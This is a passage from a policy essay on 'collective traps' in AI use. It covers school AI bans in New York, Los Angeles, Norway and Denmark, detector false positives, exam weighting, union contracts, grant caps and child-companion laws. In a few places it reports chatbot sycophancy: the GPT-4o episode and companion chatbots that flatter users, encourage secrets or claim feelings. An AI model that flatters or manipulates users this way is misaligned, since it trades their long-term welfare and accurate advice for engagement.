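Most of the remedies so far address the individual error. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch if its testers had serious concerns, even when user tests looked good. It also changed how it used feedback, added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and began working on measures of long-term usefulness. Some of its research with MIT, including the four-week trial described earlier, measured users' loneliness and social lives directly.

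*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimizing chatbots for well-being, criticizes ratings collected within a single session because they favour whatever feels supportive at the time. Asking people again a month later is a sensible step, and should catch some of the regret they feel only after the session.

Optimising for longer-term outcomes isn't enough if developers still measure only behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), for example, describes how Pinterest trained its recommendation system to predict deeper engagement and whether users take up new interests. In the company's tests, this raised both engagement and retention. But retention alone doesn't show that users benefit, because people also return for years to things they wish they could quit.

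Even a perfect measure of long-term well-being could miss a collective trap. Suppose a developer gives a new essay-writing feature to most students in the ranked world, withholds it from a random few for a year, and measures everyone's welfare without error. The students with the feature end up at about −2 and those without it at about −5. The developer concludes that the feature raised its users' welfare by about 3. Every student could honestly confirm this and feel no regret, although all of them would have been at 0 if nobody had been given it.

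Better ways of combining people's preferences don't solve this either. The usual method adds up all users' utilities, an approach that *The Sign Estimator* (2025) traces to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Because people want different things, researchers have proposed alternatives, such as tailoring the AI to each person or protecting the group it serves worst. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews several of these and treats the choice of whose preferences count as the central welfare question.

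That question matters when users disagree, but the students in the ranked world are identical, so they don't disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures externalities between people, but only those that come from differences in what people want from a shared system, not the effect on a student when her classmates start using it.

Developers could detect that harm by giving a new feature to whole schools chosen at random, rather than to random individuals, and comparing students' welfare between schools. This would take more schools and more time than an ordinary user test. It would also miss the effects of competition between students at different schools, such as for university places, so the feature's true collective value could be lower than measured.

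Even a developer that ran this test and found a trap couldn't free its users by itself. If it withdrew the feature, each student in the ranked world would still gain 3 by getting the same help from a rival developer.

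## Attempts to limit AI use together

A developer that withdraws a harmful feature may lose its users to a rival, but a school district, a union or a government can set a binding limit for many people at once. If AI users are in a collective trap, we would expect them to want a shared limit, comply with it, and be better off under it. Many people do want limits on AI in schools. How well people comply with a limit seems to depend mostly on whether anyone can check, and there is very little evidence on whether limits leave people better off.

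### Two school districts that banned AI twice

The first bans came soon after ChatGPT's release. The Los Angeles school district banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it by May, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

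Those blocks didn't apply to pupils' own phones and computers. A pupil whose classmates used ChatGPT for homework still had to compete with them, so the quick end of these bans is weak evidence of what an effective ban would have done.

In March 2026, New York City proposed leaving most decisions about pupils' AI use to individual teachers. After a backlash, the new schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted the draft "missed the mark." On 2 September, the city announced a much stricter policy, and Los Angeles announced its own later the same day. Norway had already announced national limits in June, while Denmark has only recommendations.

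| | Who decided | What pupils may not do | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Mayor and chancellor | Use generative AI at school up to eighth grade, for one year | Use a few supervised tools in some high school classes |
| Los Angeles | School district | Use generative AI on district devices in any grade, for one year | Use their own devices at home |
| Norway | National government | Use generative AI at ages 6 to 13, with few exceptions | Use it under supervision from 14, and more freely when older |
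| Denmark | Each school's board | Whatever the school decides | Whatever the school decides |

(The Danish arrangement comes from Eurydice, a European network that describes national school systems.)

New York's rule covers about 600,000 children, and many people had asked for it. More than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms, according to Engadget's *NYC bans the use of generative AI tools in public schools*. But few of the public arguments for the ban were about competition between pupils. Samuels talked about critical thinking, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani talked about companies profiting from children and collecting their data. World Journal's *紐約師生反高中AI試點 籲擴大校園禁令* reports that campaigners at an October rally to extend the ban to high schools cited privacy, learning and the environment. These may be good reasons for a ban, but they would apply even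 if pupils were not in a collective trap.

One high school student at the meeting said that some classmates relied on AI for their homework, and that teachers found it hard to keep setting the kind of work they used to. If teachers stop setting that work, students who never use AI lose it too.

### When the supplier won't turn it off

New York enforces its ban partly by having AI features removed from software its schools already use. It listed 38 products, but several companies insisted theirs didn't contain the kind of AI the city prohibits, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's AI ban confusion*. Many other suppliers turned their AI features off, because the city buys only from companies that follow its policies.

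Google refused, and in November it warned that schools that turned off AI for students would also lose Google Search on their school accounts, as Chalkbeat's *Mamdani pushes back on Google’s classroom AI bundle* reports. The city found a way to block Google's AI without Google's help, but some parents said their children could still reach it. Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026) reports that schools in Los Angeles, Chicago and elsewhere have also blocked it, and that parents from eight states have sued to remove Gemini from Google's education products.

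Google says it is testing a version that guides students through problems instead of quickly giving answers. That may well be a better product, but tying it to Search makes AI harder to avoid for a reason unrelated to how well it teaches. This resembles the tactics described at the start, such as TikTok hiding comments from people without an account. Samuels says the city may switch to another search engine, but its schools also rely on Google Classroom, so leaving Google altogether would be hard.

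### What a year without AI can show

About 70 educators, parents, students and others will help decide New York's policy for next year, and Our Town Downtown's *School Is Back in Session With New AI Limitations* says they will publish a report on the ban. They will struggle to measure its effect. City officials admitted before the ban that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). The city also limited screen time at the same time, so if test scores rise in the spring, nobody will know which change caused the rise.

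The supervised tools in high schools offer a better opportunity for a study. Up to 50,000 students will use them. If more classes want the tools than the city can include, it could choose among those classes at random and compare how much students learn with and without the tools. This would measure the tools' effect on a whole class, but not the effect of a ban.

Norway's reason for restricting AI in elementary schools is closer to what the learning trials studied. Its prime minister said that AI makes young children more likely to skip important steps in their education, according to Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026). The rules took effect only in August, so it is too early to know whether they help.

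Supporters of the Norwegian rules can point to the country's experience with phones. The Next Web's *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn* credits the 2024 national smartphone ban with less bullying and better grades, but the study it cites, by Sara Abrahamsson, covered more than 400 middle schools and examined bans that individual schools had introduced in earlier years. Her results are encouraging about phones but a weak guide to AI, because a phone ban removes a distraction during lessons, while much of the worry about AI concerns homework.

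Lance Izumi of the Pacific Research Institute, a California think tank, argues for slowing down because nobody has tracked the learning of students who use AI over the long term (Wickham, 2026, *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins*). The study of Chinese secondary schools did track students for up to 30 months, but it wasn't an experiment, so he is still right that firm evidence is lacking.

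### Rules that schools seldom enforce

New York is unusual, because few American schools ban student AI use outright. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. 48% encouraged student use within rules and 46% discouraged it without a ban, so at most about 6% could have banned it. Most (58%) had no written policy on generative AI.

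Gallup, by contrast, found that 74% of pupils said their school had a policy. Both figures may be right. Pupils may count a rule that a teacher announced in class, and the principals surveyed include those at elementary schools, which need a policy less.

Principals also seem to know little about how students use AI. Only half reported any misuse, and nearly half reported no disciplinary action. Yet in the survey of high school students described earlier, only a quarter said they had never used AI in ways their teachers would disapprove of. Again, part of the gap exists because the principals' figures include elementary schools, but most misuse probably goes unpunished.

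Universities mostly leave AI rules to instructors. *Silent on Code?* (2026) examined guidance at 27 Canadian institutions. At 8 of the 13 polytechnics and 4 of the 14 universities, students may not use AI unless the instructor permits it.

A rule limiting AI use in a single course has an advantage if the instructor grades on a curve, because it covers all the students competing for those grades. But students also compete with people in other courses for jobs and scholarships. A student who follows the rule may end up with a lower average than one whose instructors allow AI.

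Most of the Middlebury students expected that they would comply with a ban. If they did, much of the pressure to adopt AI would ease. In the small model's main example, though, each student would still gain 3 by breaking the ban.

### Detectors and false accusations

The threat of punishment could outweigh that gain of 3. Suppose software detects half of all AI-written essays, and a student who is caught loses 8. A student who cheats can expect an average loss of 4 from the penalty against a gain of 3, so she is better off writing the essay herself.

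But detectors also flag honest work. If they flag 1% of honest essays, each honest student expects to lose only 0.08, which is far better than the −2 she gets when everyone uses the chatbot. The rate can be much higher for non-native English speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average labelled 61% of them as AI-written. At that rate, an honest student would expect to lose about 4.9, so the ban would leave her worse off than if everyone used the chatbot.

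Detectors have improved since then. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on longer texts. But not every school uses the best one, and no detector can identify an argument that a student got from a chatbot and wrote up in her own words.

Even a good detector has a problem that gets worse as a ban succeeds:

| | 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written | 10 of 1,000 essays are AI-written |
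|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays that the detector flags (half) | 50 | 5 |
| Honest essays that it flags (1%) | 9 | 10 |
| Share of flagged students who are innocent | 15% | 67% |

If a teacher treats the flag as proof, most of the students she punishes in the class that cheats least would therefore be innocent. She could ask each flagged student to explain the essay in person, which would clear many of the innocent ones. But this would take time, and nervous students may explain their own work badly.

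### Changing what counts towards the mark

Some universities have stopped trying to ban AI use in work they can't supervise. An instructor quoted in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) describes a "two-lane" policy under which instructors may set any AI rules for supervised exams but may not forbid AI in take-home work.

Giving supervised exams more weight could end a trap without anyone policing homework. In the small model, a student who uses the chatbot accepts an absolute loss of 2 because she gains 5 in rank. Suppose that gain shrinks in proportion to the share of the mark that comes from unsupervised work. If the share is half, she gains 2.5 in rank and still comes out ahead by 0.5. Once supervised exams count for more than 60% of the mark, she gains less than 2 in rank and stops using the chatbot, even if her classmates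 keep using it.

Courses show some sign of moving toward supervised assessment. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues compared outlines for the same courses at one university over time and found that the share of marks from unsupervised work had fallen since its peak during the pandemic. But the fall began before ChatGPT, as teaching returned to normal, and the typical share was still higher than before the pandemic. The return of supervised exams may therefore have little to do with AI, although these exams could be one reason grades there changed so little.

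Exams also have drawbacks. A two-hour exam can't show whether a student can plan and revise a long piece of research. Oral exams test understanding more directly, but giving 200 students 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. Some students who know the material do badly under time pressure or in front of an examiner. If essays teach things that exams don't test, a university that drops essays loses some of the learning it wanted to protect.

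### A ban or a shared tutor

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that schools might adopt a structured AI tool together instead of banning AI. Pupils would then keep whatever the AI can teach them. In the small model, a ban returns everyone to 0, while a class that used only the tutoring chatbot from the earlier example would end up at 1.

Each student preferred the ghostwriter, worth 3 to her, to the tutor, worth 2. Supervised exams make this problem much easier to solve. If they count for half of the mark, the ghostwriter is worth only 0.5 to her and the tutor 1.5. In this example, she prefers the tutor as soon as exams count for more than a quarter of the mark, whereas the threshold is 60% if her choice is between the ghostwriter and no AI. This leaves out how much the tutor would help her do well in the exam, so the real threshold for preferring the tutor might be lower.

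All of this assumes that students would use the tutor properly. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo in which nearly all students tried the tutor at least once. But the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The students' gains were similar to those from practising on the same website without AI, so the tutor may have added little.

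This makes a shared tutor look less promising than Bursztyn and colleagues hoped, at least if schools only give students access. Using a tutor during lessons may work better, as it did in Sierra Leone.

New York is trying something similar in its high schools, but on a small scale. Each school may use the approved tools in at most five classes, with a trained educator present. ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI* reports that English classes may use one tool for up to 15 minutes a week and maths classes another for up to 20. The English limit comes to nine hours over a 36-week school year. Such short use is unlikely to do much harm, but it may be too little for the city to detect a benefit. In early December, Chalkbeat still described the five programmes as forthcoming, and the city hadn't yet introduced the AI lessons it had promised all high school students.

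### Writers, researchers and journals

The best-known workplace limit on AI is the contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in September 2023. Under the contract, studios could not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, or treat AI text as source material in a way that would reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, but writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed. The same year, the actors' union won a rule that studios need a performer's consent to create a digital copy of the performer.

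These clauses protect workers from their employers more than from each other. A screenwriter who drafts twice as fast with AI could still win work from one who refuses to use it. But the clauses do prevent a studio from forcing its writers to use AI because a rival is using it, and the union can enforce them because it bargains with nearly all of the large studios together. They don't bind companies that make videos without union writers. Their effect on writers' jobs is hard to measure because, for other reasons, studios ordered fewer series after the strike.

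A freelance programmer can't get the same protection as easily. Her competitors live all over the world, and any who agreed to write their own letters would lose work to those who used AI.

An employer can also limit AI to protect the people its staff serve. New York City's public schools allow teachers to use AI for planning lessons but not for grading, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). A teacher might lose an absolute gain, such as an evening that AI would have saved her, but her pupils may get fairer marks or more useful comments.

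Funders can more easily limit how much people submit than control how they write it. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. It set the limit after noticing that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, some of which AI may have written. The NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially written, but that is much harder to check than the number of applications.

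In the earlier example of 50 grant applicants, a cap of one proposal each would keep all 500 days that AI could save them. The NIH's cap of six a year is much looser, since few researchers ever sent more than that. It stops someone from sending 40, but everyone else can still cancel out each other's gains by going from one application to two.

arXiv, the preprint site described earlier, has also restricted what people can submit. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles and opinion papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. AI had made such papers quick to produce, and the site's volunteer moderators couldn't keep up. The rule protects the moderators, but it passes some of the work to journal reviewers, who were already short of time.

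Journals that tried to ban AI writing have mostly dropped their bans. *Science* prohibited AI-generated text in January 2023 but began to allow it that November, provided authors disclosed it. A strict ban would have been hard to enforce, and it would have most hurt scientists whose first language isn't English, since they seem to gain the most from AI's help with writing.

### Companions for children

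Legislators have mainly tried to protect users of AI companions. A New York law signed in October 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. The chatbot may not flatter the child, encourage secrets or suggest that it is a real person with feelings. The state's attorney general can sue developers, and the penalties could include shutting a chatbot down, according to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). California's law, signed in September, requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit.

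The New York law takes effect in January 2027, so there are no results yet. A policy analyst quoted by the Associated Press thinks some of its categories are too vague to separate prohibited behaviour from ordinary friendliness. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots für Minderjährige beschränkt*, a trade association objects that the law restricts free speech and would deprive teenagers of access to education.

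A law like this might help companies stop competing to flatter users. People in the experiments on sycophancy preferred the chatbot that took their side, so a company that made its companion less flattering could lose teenagers to a rival. If the state enforces the same rule against every company, none loses users to a more flattering competitor by obeying it. But the law wouldn't do much for a teenager whose friends stay home talking to chatbots, because it changes how a companion behaves without limiting how long anyone uses it.

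Age limits come closer to addressing that problem. Italy requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI, and the US Congress has discussed a bill to keep companies from offering chatbots to minors. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Teenagers could get around that by lying about their age or moving to a general assistant, which is probably the main weakness of a limit set by one company. Researchers could still use the change to compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, and check whether those who lost access spent more time with friends or switched to another chatbot.

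### People who lose from a limit

An effective limit on AI use can still do harm if it takes away benefits that don't depend on whether others use AI. New York's school restrictions allow assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, and Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) reports that English learners may also use AI if they need it to follow lessons.

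A ban can still work with exceptions like these. In the small model, the chatbot's absolute gain is 6 for the dyslexic student instead of 2. If she is the only one in a class of 30 who may use it, she ends up with 2 in absolute terms and 5 in rank, for a total of 7. Each of her classmates loses less than 0.2 in rank, and even that loss may be fair if her spelling used to hide how much she knew. Their loss grows with the number of exceptions, so a school would have to decide who qualifies, and families who can pay for a diagnosis may find it easier to get one.

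Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, told Education Week that better-off children in New York will learn to use AI whatever the schools do, and that poor children will suffer. Campos and Singleton's survey gives his worry some support, finding that American schools with more disadvantaged pupils already had less AI training, fewer tools and less guidance than other schools.

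Whether he is right depends partly on how better-off children use AI at home. If it tutors them, New York's ban will widen the gap in what rich and poor children know. If it writes their homework, poorer children may learn more but could still get lower marks. Middle school marks help decide who gets into the city's selective high schools, so poorer children could lose places to those who had AI at home.
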